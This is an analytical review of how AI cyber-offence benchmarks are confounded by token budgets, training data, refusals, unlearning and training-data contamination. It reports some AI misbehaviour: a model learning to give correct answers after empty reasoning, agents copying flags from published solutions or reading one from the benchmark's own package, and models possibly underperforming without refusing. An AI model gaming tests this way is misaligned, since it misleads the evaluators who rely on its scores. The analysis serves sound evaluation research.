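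Even 50 million tokens may not be enough to show the most a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 CTFs, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Different budgets also make some published scores hard to compare. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solves expert-level CTFs 73% of the time with up to 50 million tokens, but it tested models from before August 2025 with no more than 2.5 million.

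The longest of these tests is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the performance of seven models released up to February 2026 rose steadily with larger budgets and showed no sign of levelling off.

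McFadyen and colleagues tested five models, including two newer ones, on the same network with up to 100 million tokens. Performance leveled off for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have reached the limit of its ability, and for Mythos Preview, which was already completing a large share of the steps.

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. The best recent models complete tasks of roughly 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of 14 hours when given 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in task length is about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

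This weakens one argument for general ability as the explanation. AISI used the smaller budget when it found that task length in security doubled every 4.7 months, about as fast as in software engineering. Growth 60% steeper would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods. The close match between security and programming may therefore be partly due to the smaller budget.

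### Do stronger models gain more?

In AISI's tests, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, which matches the results of the six-hour runs on ExploitGym. AISI used the same type of harness for all its models, so the difference probably comes at least partly from the models, though AISI can't say exactly how much.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks on the CTFs, succeeded more consistently, and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. The first two improvements were largest on the hardest tasks, where an agent probably needs many steps and corrections.

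If a stronger model gets more successes from the same feedback, feedback and reasoning are complements, and we can't credit the extra successes to either one alone.

The pattern isn't universal. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran several models on Cybench with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then calculated what each would have scored if stopped at $0.80.

| Model | Score at $0.80 | Score at full budget | Gain in points |
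|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 |

The best model gained the least, but it had little room to improve. Models also got very different amounts of feedback for the same spending. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is cheap, averaged 145 tool calls per attempt at the full budget, compared with 24 for Opus 4.8. DeepSeek was still solving some puzzles after more than 800 calls. On these puzzles, a model can apparently make up for weaker individual steps by taking many more of them.

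More interaction doesn't help with every kind of security work. Kassianik and colleagues also gave the agents a defensive task, investigating past attacks through a company's logs. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's budget to $4.20 per question raised its score from 73.0% to only 73.9%. They found that agents often spent the extra money on further searches after missing the crucial piece of evidence.

Stronger models may also benefit less from retries, even as they benefit more from long attempts, because a model that can recover from its mistakes has less need to start again. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens, on five benchmarks outside security. On all five, newer models tended to gain less from dividing the tokens among ten attempts, and a few did worse with ten attempts than with one.

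None of these budget experiments isolates the effect of feedback, because extra tokens allow more reasoning as well as more test results. McFadyen and colleagues came closer by comparing agents that were told whether their submitted answers were correct with agents that weren't. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that the models answered without tools, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this information and 9.3 without it. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the information had no statistically significant effect on success. But the agents there could see the output of their commands in both conditions, so the comparison measures only the value of being told the final result. They didn't run this comparison on security tasks.

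A more direct experiment would hide the output itself. In the picture-viewer example, a weaker and a stronger model could each work with the full crash report, with only the fact that the program crashed, or with no result at all. Both models would get the same number of tokens and test runs in each condition. If hiding the report reduced the stronger model's successes more than the weaker model's, that would show that the stronger model makes better use of feedback, and doesn't just reason better or keep going for longer.

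## Changing what the model is trained on

Comparisons between finished models couldn't show what training contributed, because companies rarely publish what is in their training data. Researchers can measure this more directly with a controlled experiment, in which they add or remove training material for one model and see how its scores change.

Even then, we may not know what the model learned. Suppose we train a model on records of successful searches for flaws like the caption bug, and its score rises. The model may have gained *knowledge*, such as the fact that programs must check lengths that come from files. It may have learned a *procedure*, such as testing a suspicion with a specially made picture before reporting it. Or it may have learned the *format* of the test, such as where to write its commands so that the harness can read them. Learning the format raises the score but helps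 little against real software.

Researchers have added security text, recorded solutions to security tasks, and tasks for the model to practise on while a program checks its answers.

### More security text

Cisco's Foundation AI group made Foundation-Sec-8B by further training Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, on 8 billion tokens of security text. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how they then turned it into a reasoning model in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*. They first trained it on about two million worked examples written by another model, of which more than a quarter concerned security and about a third were mathematics and programming problems. They then used reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program could check.

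The closest comparison is with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base model. The table also includes Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which was trained on the same 8 billion tokens of security text but not trained to reason step by step.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying vulnerabilities | 53.1% | 70.4% | 75.3% |
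| Classifying vulnerabilities from 2024–2025 | 47.3% | 61.6% | 70.4% |
| Identifying attack techniques (F1 score) | 13.2% | 35.8% | 49.1% |
| Security quiz (CyberMetric-2000) | 85.1% | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| Security quiz (SecBench) | 74.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.8% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 82.3% | 82.3% | 79.9% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 47.9% | 43.6% | 43.3% |

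The largest gains are on narrow tasks, such as the classification tests, in which the model reads a description of a vulnerability and names its type in a standard catalogue. The gain is about as large on recent entries as on the original test, so memorization of specific entries probably explains little of it. The model seems to have learned the catalogue and how people apply it, which is real domain knowledge. But the extra training didn't improve scores on the two broad security quizzes. The gains are probably concentrated on the narrow tests because the worked examples used in training included questions about the same catalogues.

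Yang and colleagues also tested the model just before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. This stage added about 6 points on each classification test and nearly 10 on attack techniques, but almost nothing on the quizzes. They interpret this pattern as a sign of better analytical reasoning, but better instruction-following could also explain it. The same stage raised the model's score from 9.6% to 54.8% on HotpotQA, a general test that requires combining facts from several documents, and they attribute the low starting score mainly to a failure to follow instructions. DeepHat, another small security model in their comparison, lost points because it often failed to put its answer on the last line, where the scoring program looked for it.

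Yang and colleagues' early attempts at reinforcement learning also show that a model can get right answers without reasoning better. The reward depended only on the final answer, and the model learned to give correct answers after empty or meaningless reasoning, sometimes a single word. The researchers had to add a penalty to stop this.

None of the ten security tests requires the model to find or exploit a flaw in code. The results show that security text can teach a small model to classify flaws that people have already described, a much easier task than finding the caption bug.

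### Recorded solutions

A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, including its reasoning, commands and their results. Training on successful trajectories teaches the skill that CTFs measure more directly than training on text does. In two studies, a group at Amazon and Monash University trained the open Qwen3 models this way and tested them on 323 puzzles from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench.

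*Cyber-Zero* describes a way to produce trajectories without running any puzzles. One copy of the model DeepSeek-V3 plays a contestant, and a second copy plays the contestant's computer, inventing a plausible result for each command. The second copy is given a public write-up of the solution and can give a short hint when the contestant is stuck. This produced 9,464 training trajectories from 6,188 write-ups. The researchers excluded write-ups from every competition used in the three test sets.

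Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran real puzzles instead in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. They set up 658 from a public teaching archive, after removing three that also appeared in the test sets. DeepSeek-V3 and another open model solved 274 of them. The researchers kept at most two successful attempts per puzzle, which left 486 trajectories.

| Qwen3-32B | Trajectories | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All puzzles |
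|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| After CTF-Dojo | 486 | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| After Cyber-Zero | 9,464 | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |

The model solved 71 puzzles before the extra training, 103 after training on CTF-Dojo and 108 after training on Cyber-Zero. CTF-Dojo, whose trajectories come from real runs, produced almost the same gain with about a twentieth as many trajectories. The large increase in the Cybench column is only from two puzzles to seven.

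Format explains some of this, because both studies recorded their trajectories in the style of the harness they later used for testing. The clearest case is SWE-agent-LM-7B, a small model specialised in software engineering, which solved none of the puzzles before the Cyber-Zero training and 16.7% afterwards. An ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size rose from 10.8% to 16.8%. Since the two models finished with almost the same score, most of the specialised model's gain probably came from learning to operate the harness. Its initial zero is therefore poor evidence for *Cyber-Zero*'s conclusion that skill at software engineering doesn't transfer to security, because the zero was caused by a failure to follow instructions. The 32B version is better evidence, because it could follow basic instructions and still scored 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for its ordinary counterpart.

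The models probably learned more than a format. If they had learned only that, the gains should have levelled off after a small number of examples, but in both studies scores mostly kept rising with more. With CTF-Dojo, the 32B model's score rose almost in a straight line from 22.0% to 31.9%. The 14B model was the exception, but only with small amounts of data. With a tenth of the Cyber-Zero puzzles, it scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below its untrained score of 60.4%, and with all of them it reached 73.6%. Training on 100 CTF-Dojo trajectories left it at about 20% overall, and training on 486 raised it to 25.7%.

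Most of the rest looks like procedure, meaning me­thodical trial and error rather than new facts.

The models seem mainly to have learned what to try next and how to recover when an attempt fails. Training the 14B model on three simulated attempts at each puzzle instead of one, using the same puzzles and write-ups, raised its score on NYU CTF Bench from 5.7% to 9.9%. The trained agents were also better at reading messy output and got stuck less often.

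Zhuo and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know a particular solution. They gave six models the 658 puzzles with and without matching public write-ups, from which they had deleted the flags. The average number solved rose from 168 to 217. Only 150 puzzles had a matching write-up, so the write-ups apparently turned failure into success on about a third of those. This is a rough estimate of how much instance recall could help, although a write-up in the prompt is more complete than most memorized solutions would be.

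### Practice on generated puzzles

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the more successful ones more likely in future. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) used this method to train Llama-3.1-8B with access to Python. They wrote a program that generates 50 types of cryptography puzzle and gives each puzzle a new key and flag. Training ran for about 250 steps, and at each step the model made eight attempts at each of four easy puzzles. An attempt earned 1 point for the right flag, 0.5 for code that ran without errors, 0.2 for a valid request to run code and 0.1 for an answer in the right format.

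After training, the model's pass@8 on test puzzles was between 88% and 90%, depending on whether it had received hints during training. The starting score is less certain, because the paper's introduction gives 35% and its results table gives 10%. The paper attributes the final scores to the easy puzzles, so the two starting figures may refer to different sets of puzzles. The gain is large either way, at least 53 points from 35% or at least 78 points from 10%.

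Pass@8 also overstates how dependable the model is. Muzsai and colleagues report how often at least five of the eight attempts succeeded, which rose from 2% to only 14% with hints and 24% without them.

Their training records help separate gains in formatting from gains in skill. The share of answers in the right format rose from about 40% to nearly 80%, mostly within the first 50 steps. The share of attempts that found the flag rose gradually throughout training, from 10% to 30%. If only correctly formatted answers could count, the success rate among them rose from 25% (10 out of 40) to about 38% (30 out of 80). Better formatting would then account for a doubling of the overall success rate, and better solutions for a further increase of about half.

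The model also learned to wait for its code to run. At first, it often wrote working code and then made up an answer before the code had run, which ended the attempt. Waiting for results would help with almost any task that involves tools.

The test puzzles use new keys and flags, so a model can't solve them by recalling specific puzzles from training. But they belong to the same 50 types as the training puzzles, and it could do well by learning one recipe for each type. Muzsai and colleagues therefore tested whether the skills transferred to two other settings.

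The first was a set of 120 picoCTF puzzles from six categories, including web and forensics. Pass@8 rose to 18% for two of the three training variants, from either 7% or 10% (the paper is inconsistent here too). The variant trained without hints, which had been the most consistent on cryptography, gained only one percentage point. The paper doesn't break the results down by category, so the extra successes may all have been cryptography puzzles. The agent also couldn't efficiently handle the files that come with 95 of the 120 puzzles, which limited how much transfer the test could show.

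The second was a quiz of 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. One variant improved from about 4% to 19%, and the other two didn't improve. Someone guessing at random among eight options would have a 66% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Muzsai and colleagues take the improvement as a sign of adaptability, but scores this far below chance suggest that most of the answers were unusable, and that the variant that improved had mainly become better at giving an answer at all.

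### Removing security knowledge

Removal is the natural counterpart to these experiments. If security knowledge in the training data matters, a model without it should do worse.

*Unlearning* trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. Li, Pan and colleagues made it a standard experiment in 2024 with *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Their method lowered scores on the cybersecurity questions almost to the level of guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. Later that year, Łucki and colleagues showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that such methods left much of the knowledge in the model but made it harder to reach. A small amount of further training, even on unrelated examples, could recover it.

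We can't tell from a lower quiz score whether the model has become a worse attacker. Quiz scores and other security skills can change independently, as they did for Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, and Zhuo and colleagues consider multiple-choice sets of limited use because results depend heavily on how the prompt is phrased. An agent can also make up for missing knowledge by reading documentation or running experiments, but if it has never heard of a class of flaw, it may not know what to look up. Missing knowledge can stop an agent, as it did when Sonnet 3.5's attack on the simulated Equifax network failed until a toolkit supplied the technical steps.

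Testing this requires running the original and unlearned models as agents, in the same harness, on both security and ordinary programming tasks. A drop in performance on the security tasks alone would suggest that the missing knowledge mattered. If programming performance fell just as much, the unlearning had probably damaged the model more generally.

Filtering the data before training is cleaner in principle, because the model never learns the material. It is also expensive, since it requires training two models from scratch, and it is hard to decide what to remove. Exploit write-ups are easy to identify, but a model can also learn good programming from a patch that adds the missing length check to the picture viewer. Removing every such patch might make the model worse at programming, which would also lower its security scores. A fair comparison would remove an equal amount of unrelated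 code from the second model's data.

Anthropic has tried selective reduction on a leading model, Claude Opus 4.7. When it announced the model in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It didn't explain how, and outsiders can't tell how well the efforts worked.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%. The difference is about 11 of 1,507 tasks, small enough to be chance. But *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier report on Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.6 a score of 67% on the same benchmark, which would put Opus 4.7 six points ahead. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi describes the two models' cyber abilities as similar.

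The reduction may have worked even though the scores are similar. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 is notably better than its predecessor at software engineering, and if security skill usually rises with programming skill, the reduction could be why its security scores didn't rise too. Its lower score on ExploitGym also suggests that the reduction had an effect, but its tendency to stop early there looks more like a change in persistence than a loss of knowledge. Scores from a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction would settle the question, if Anthropic has one and chose to publish them.

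### When a higher score means fewer refusals

Companies train their models to refuse some security requests, and this can hide ability that the model already has. In the simplest case,

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on attempted tasks.

A model that refuses half the tasks and solves 60% of the others scores 30%. If further training only stops the refusals, and the refused tasks are as hard as the rest, the score doubles to 60%.

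OpenAI's security models show how large this effect can be. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the general model GPT-5.6 Sol for approved security professionals. OpenAI trained it to refuse less and to perform better on certain tasks, such as finding zero-days and developing exploits. On an internal test of how often models respond to advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and Sol completed 1.5%. Sol still completed only 2.0% when the external filters that screen its requests were switched off, so nearly all the refusals came from the model itself. The remaining 93-point gap mostly reflects a difference in willingness and is little evidence of a difference in skill.

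GPT-5.6-Cyber had mixed results on tests of skill. It did better than Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding serious new flaws. It did worse on another internal test that combines finding flaws with writing reports, and OpenAI attributes this to its shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, which OpenAI considers harder than ExploitGym, Sol did best with the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. If the special training had improved exploit building in general, we would expect it to help on ExploitBench too. GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to use more tokens, so its gains may partly come from doing more work per task.

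The same problem affects GPT-6 Cyber, a version of OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra that appeared in November 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), it completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench. Astra refused all of them, so its score of zero doesn't measure its ability. A test of finding flaws in websites allows a better comparison because both models attempted it. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws and Astra found 32%.

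Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most security tasks, including tasks that Astra had attempted without refusing. This is good evidence of some added skill, but it can still mislead because a model may perform below its ability without openly refusing, which would not be counted as a refusal.

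A better design would use three versions of one model: the original, one trained only to stop refusing, and one trained both to stop refusing and to do security tasks. Comparing the first two would show the effect of refusals, and comparing the last two would show how much ability the security training added. The training against refusals should not teach any security techniques. It could, for example, reward the model for agreeing to start a task and not for how it carries it out. All three versions would also need the same token budget.

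### From small models to the frontier

The controlled experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently. A small model gains a lot from learning to format its commands and wait for their results. A leading model of 2026 already does both, so it could gain much less from the same training. But a stronger model can also solve harder practice tasks, which gives it more successful attempts to learn from. Muzsai and colleagues had to train only on easy puzzles because the model found the flag too rarely on harder ones.

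Among the small models, the gain from training doesn't change reliably with size. CTF-Dojo training added 5.6 points for both the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3 and 9.9 for the 32B version. With Cyber-Zero training, the older Qwen2.5 models gained 6.0 points at 7B, 10.8 at 14B and 4.6 at 32B. Neither pattern is a sound basis for predicting gains in models many times larger.

For leading models, the most useful figures available are OpenAI's scores on ExploitGym. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, and The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives 42.4% for the general model Astra. Astra beat the previous generation's specialised model by about 10 points, and specialised training added another 6, some of which may come from fewer refusals.

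This suggests that progress in general models contributed more than the final security training did, which fits Anthropic's statement that its Opus 5 wasn't specifically trained for cyber tasks. But the 10 points aren't a reliable measure of general ability, because Astra's training may have included security material before OpenAI made the specialised version.

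## Comparing tasks from before and after the training cutoff

Outsiders can't remove security material from a leading model's training data, but as a rough substitute they can compare its scores on tasks published before and after its training cutoff. Suppose the first report on the picture viewer's caption bug was published in March 2026. A model whose training data ends in January 2026 can't have read the report, so it can't find the bug through instance recall. If a model's scores depend heavily on instance recall, they should be lower on tasks published after its cutoff.

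### Separating recall from difficulty

A lower score on newer tasks is weak evidence of recall, because the newer tasks may be harder. People and automated tools tend to find the easy flaws in a project first, leaving the subtler ones for later. Competition organisers may also write harder puzzles now that contestants can use language models. If the newer tasks are easier, a model's score might not fall even if it relied on recall for the older ones.

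Adding a second model with a later cutoff helps. In the invented scores below, both models could have seen the older tasks in training, but only the late-cutoff model could have seen the newer ones.

| Invented scores | Tasks published before both cutoffs | Tasks published between the two cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Early-cutoff model | 40% | 30% |
| Late-cutoff model | 50% | 45% |

Both models do worse on the newer tasks, so those tasks are probably harder. But the late-cutoff model's lead grows from 10 points to 15. The *difference in differences* is the change in that lead:

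(45 − 30) − (50 − 40) = 5 points.

This is the estimated effect of exposure to the newer tasks, assuming the gap in ability would otherwise have been 10 points on both sets. Someone who looked only at the early-cutoff model might have attributed its whole 10-point fall to recall.

The gap in ability may not be constant, though. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was barely ahead of other models at reaching the faulty code but far ahead at running its own code. If the newer tasks are harder, a stronger model could extend its lead by 5 points without having seen any of them. The estimated exposure effect also depends on whether we assume the gap or the ratio stays the same. The late-cutoff model solves 1.25 times as many old tasks as the early-cutoff model. At the same ratio, it would solve 37.5% of the newer tasks, which makes the exposure effect 7.5 points.

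Small test sets also make the comparison imprecise. With 100 tasks in each group and independent results, the 5-point estimate has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Each group would need about 1,500 tasks for 5 points to be twice the standard error. Running both models on the same tasks somewhat reduces the number needed, but few security benchmarks have close to that many tasks.

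### Twelve recent smart contracts

A simpler approach is to use only tasks published after every model's cutoff. Anthropic did this with SCONE-bench, a benchmark of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The agent must find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit that steals the funds in a simulation. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues published results on an updated version with 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, which they give as the latest cutoff of any model they tested. With eight tries per contract, Mythos Preview was the only Anthropic model to exploit all 12. It took $35 million in simulated funds, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model.

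If the cutoffs are right, none of these models could have memorised the exploits, so memorisation can't explain Mythos Preview's perfect score or its lead, though recall of similar flaws could. The updated benchmark also has no older tasks for comparison, so it can't measure how much memorising exploits would have raised scores.

Twelve contracts is a small sample. If the true success rate on contracts like these is p, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p^12. Setting this equal to 2.5% gives p = 0.025^(1/12), or about 0.74, so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 100%. This is the rate of succeeding at least once in eight tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, about 15% per try would be enough to reach 74%.

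The 12 contracts also come from a collection of contracts exploited in real attacks, so the result doesn't measure how often the model would report a flaw in a safe contract.

### Before-and-after results in larger benchmarks

CyberGym's 1,507 vulnerabilities became public between January 2017 and April 2025. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of them from an existing collection that ends in July 2024, then added 139 newer ones. This let them test for contamination, and they found "no strong effect".

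The comparison could still have missed a moderate effect. For a model with a cutoff at the end of July 2024, only the 139 added tasks would count as new. The best systems in the original study solved about 20% of the benchmark. At that rate, chance alone could produce a difference of about seven percentage points between the old and new groups, or about a third of the score.

The finding also doesn't carry over to 2026 models. A model with a cutoff after April 2025 could have seen every flaw in CyberGym, so there is no newer group of tasks to test it on. Scores have also risen so far that recall could make a much larger difference. Ding and Wu (2026) report in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* that the open model GLM-5.3 passes 85.3% of the tasks.

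Ding and Wu's audit also shows why we can't always tell how old a CyberGym task is. In 110 tasks, the description and the patch point to a different flaw from the one behind the reference crash, and the two flaws may have become public at different times. Of GLM-5.3's 1,286 passes, 89 triggered a flaw other than the intended one, and another 10 were unclear. Counting only passes confirmed to trigger the intended flaw lowers the score to 78.8%. A model could therefore get credit for a recent task by triggering an older flaw from its training data.

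ExploitGym has no before-and-after comparison, but Wang and colleagues describe one case that GPT-5.4 can't have memorised. In October 2025, after the model's cutoff, an automated tool reported a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The report's test input crashed only a developer version of V8 with extra checks. GPT-5.4 worked out how to trigger the underlying error in the normal version and built a complete exploit, with several of the usual defences switched off. This shows that a model can exploit a difficult target without recalling the specific flaw from its training data. We can't infer a success rate from this case, because the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

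Wang and colleagues also argue that contamination is less of a concern on ExploitGym because complete exploits for most of its flaws aren't widely available. This is reasonable for flaws that automated tools found, but some of the Linux kernel tasks come from a Google programme that publishes working exploits and detailed write-ups. Comparing those tasks with the other kernel tasks wouldn't isolate the effect of recall, because flaws with published exploits are known to be exploitable, while many of the others may not be.

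Lee and Brumley write that all 41 flaws in ExploitBench were reported in 2024 or later, and they don't split the results by date. The date range is slightly doubtful, because Cheng and colleagues discuss Mythos Preview's exploit for an ExploitBench flaw with an identifier from 2023.

That exploit is good evidence against simple copying, whatever its date. The public exploits for the flaw worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the plan it used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information on the technique. A model can't recall a solution nobody has published, although it may have learned the components from other exploits.

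As Lee, Bae and Yun note in *CTFusion* (2026), Cybench's creators took its tasks from four competitions that were recent at the time. Using recent tasks was a safeguard against recall, but it works only until new models train on later data. GPT-5.5's 94% score on Cybench may reflect great skill, but we can't use the tasks' age to rule out recall.

### WebExploitGym's two cutoff rules

Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026) built WebExploitGym, a set of 25 known flaws in web applications, to test a harness that turns suspected flaws into working exploits. Their paper, *ULYSSES*, first says that every flaw became public after the tested models' training cutoffs. But a few paragraphs later, it says that the team chose models with cutoffs after the flaws became public, which would mean that the models could have read about all the flaws.

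The second statement is probably a slip, because the results, the limitations and the ethics statement are all consistent with the first. But the first may not be true of every flaw. Six of the 25 became public in 2025, the earliest in February, and the other 19 in 2026. The harness uses GLM-5, a model from 2026, to plan its attacks. The first statement holds for all 25 flaws only if the training data of GLM-5 and every other model in the test ends before February 2025. Oke and colleagues give no cutoff dates, so readers can't check. The nine flaws from August 2026 and the one from September are much safer evidence than the six from 2025.

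One of the six is much older than its listed date. The benchmark dates this command injection flaw in PhotoShow, a web photo gallery, to December 2025. This matches the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2023-53981* (2025), which was published on 22 December 2025. The identifier contains the year 2023, but MITRE's official record, *PhotoShow 3.0 Remote Code Execution via Exiftran Path Injection* (2025), shows that the security company VulnCheck reserved it only two days before publication. The flaw was apparently public years earlier. Tenable's *CVE-2023-53981* (2025) lists a write-up of code execution in the same version of PhotoShow, with a web address dated 19 July 2021. Almost any current model could have read that write-up, so we can't use the identifier or the official publication date to determine whether this flaw is new to a model.

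Oke and colleagues also record whether each flaw had a public exploit, which allows a check that doesn't depend on dates. The harness was given the public description of each flaw, but no exploit, and succeeded on 10 of the 25.

| Public exploit before the study? | Flaws | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| No | 11 | 4 (36%) |

If the models had mostly been recalling published exploits, they should have done much better on the tasks from before the cutoff. The numbers are too small to rule out a substantial effect from recall, but the four successes on tasks from after the cutoff can't be copies of a known exploit.

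Even when the date is correct, the program may not be new to the model. Oke and colleagues point out that many of these applications existed before the cutoff, so a model may have trained on the vulnerable code. This could help it find its way around the code, though it is very different from having read the answer. They also warn that the model may recall an older flaw in the same application and exploit that instead. When the agent had the public description, they checked that each exploit used the intended flaw. They skipped this check when the agent had no description, because they counted any real exploit as a discovery.

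### Why the dates are uncertain

Companies usually give a training cutoff as a single month, which makes it look more precise than it is. Reports, discussions and exploits accumulate for months after a flaw becomes public. The training data for a model with a January cutoff may include dozens of pages about a flaw from the previous spring and almost nothing about one from December. Companies can also update a model without changing its name, which may move the cutoff.

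A model's training can continue after its main collection of text ends. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, distinguish exposure to test data during initial training, during later fine-tuning and after release. If a company fine-tunes a model in June on recent security tasks, a January cutoff describes only the initial training. Developers now routinely report CyberGym scores, so they have a reason to train on similar tasks, some of which may come from the same projects.

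Developers often commit the fix for an open-source flaw to a public repository before the official report appears, sometimes with a message explaining what was wrong. CyberGym's descriptions come from such messages, which often give the flaw's approximate location and cause. If the picture viewer's developer added the missing length check in December and the report came out in March, a model with a January cutoff could have read the fix, even though the flaw would count as new to it.

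These errors usually make recall look less important than it is. Suppose reading about a flaw adds 10 points to a model's success rate, 10% of the "old" tasks are missing from the training data, and 30% of the "new" tasks were already public in some form. Exposure then adds an average of 9 points on old tasks and 3 points on new ones, so the comparison shows a gap of 6 points instead of 10. A finding of "no strong effect" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds unless someone has checked the dates.

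An agent with internet access can also find a published answer during the test, whatever its training cutoff. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in mobile applications, therefore uses the date a flaw became public, as well as the training cutoff, to decide what an agent could have drawn on. An audit of 114 successful runs found four in which the agent had looked up a published security notice. All four involved the same application, which had a flaw that had been public since 2023. Blocking internet access, as ExploitGym does except for software downloads, prevents such lookups but does not stop an agent from using memorised answers.

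### Live competitions

A competition that is still running avoids most of these problems, because its puzzles are new and the organisers haven't released solutions. An agent can search the web, as human contestants do, with little risk that it will find the answer. *CTFusion* tests agents this way. All the agents share one competition account, and the system submits only the first correct flag for each puzzle to the competition, so the agents barely affect the rankings. Each agent still sees only its own progress, so one agent's success doesn't help another.

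Lee, Bae and Yun entered agents in five competitions in 2025, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two existing harnesses. The agents solved 6.3% of the live puzzles and 14.4% of the older puzzles in NYU CTF Bench. The researchers suggest that contamination may have contributed to the gap, but the live puzzles came from different competitions and could simply have been harder. All three models are also old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could do in a live competition.

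Lee and colleagues tried to isolate recall on the old puzzles by telling the agent not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the task. The average score for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They infer that a significant part of the original score came from remembered solutions. But they also told the model to rely only on its own reasoning, which may have discouraged it from using ordinary domain knowledge. An instruction also can't make a model forget what it learned in training. The same limitation applies to ExploitBench's prompt, which tells the agent it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability.

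The effect of looking up answers is much clearer. When Lee and colleagues gave one harness a web search tool, its score on the old puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Its logs contained 71 attempts to use existing solutions, including 63 in which the agent copied a flag directly. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from there. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) notes that comparing average scores can show that recall or copying affects a benchmark, but only the record of a particular run can show how the agent solved that puzzle.

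Separating the effects of recall and difficulty in the live results would require a second set of models. The three models that Lee and colleagues tested could have seen the NYU puzzles in training but not the live ones, so they correspond to the early-cutoff model in the invented table. Solutions to many of the 2025 puzzles have probably appeared online since then, so newer models could have seen both sets. Running those models on the same puzzles in the same harnesses would provide the results for the missing row.

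## Rewritten, generated and private tasks

Researchers can also test for recall without relying on publication dates. They can alter a published task so that remembered text no longer matches it, look for signs of memorisation in the model, or write new tasks that no model has seen.

### Rewriting puzzles without changing what they do

If we renamed every variable in the picture viewer's code, the caption bug would remain and the same overlong caption would still trigger it. Such a rewrite is called *behaviour-preserving* because the program does exactly what it did before. A model that understands the flaw should still find it, but one that only recognises the text of a published function may not.

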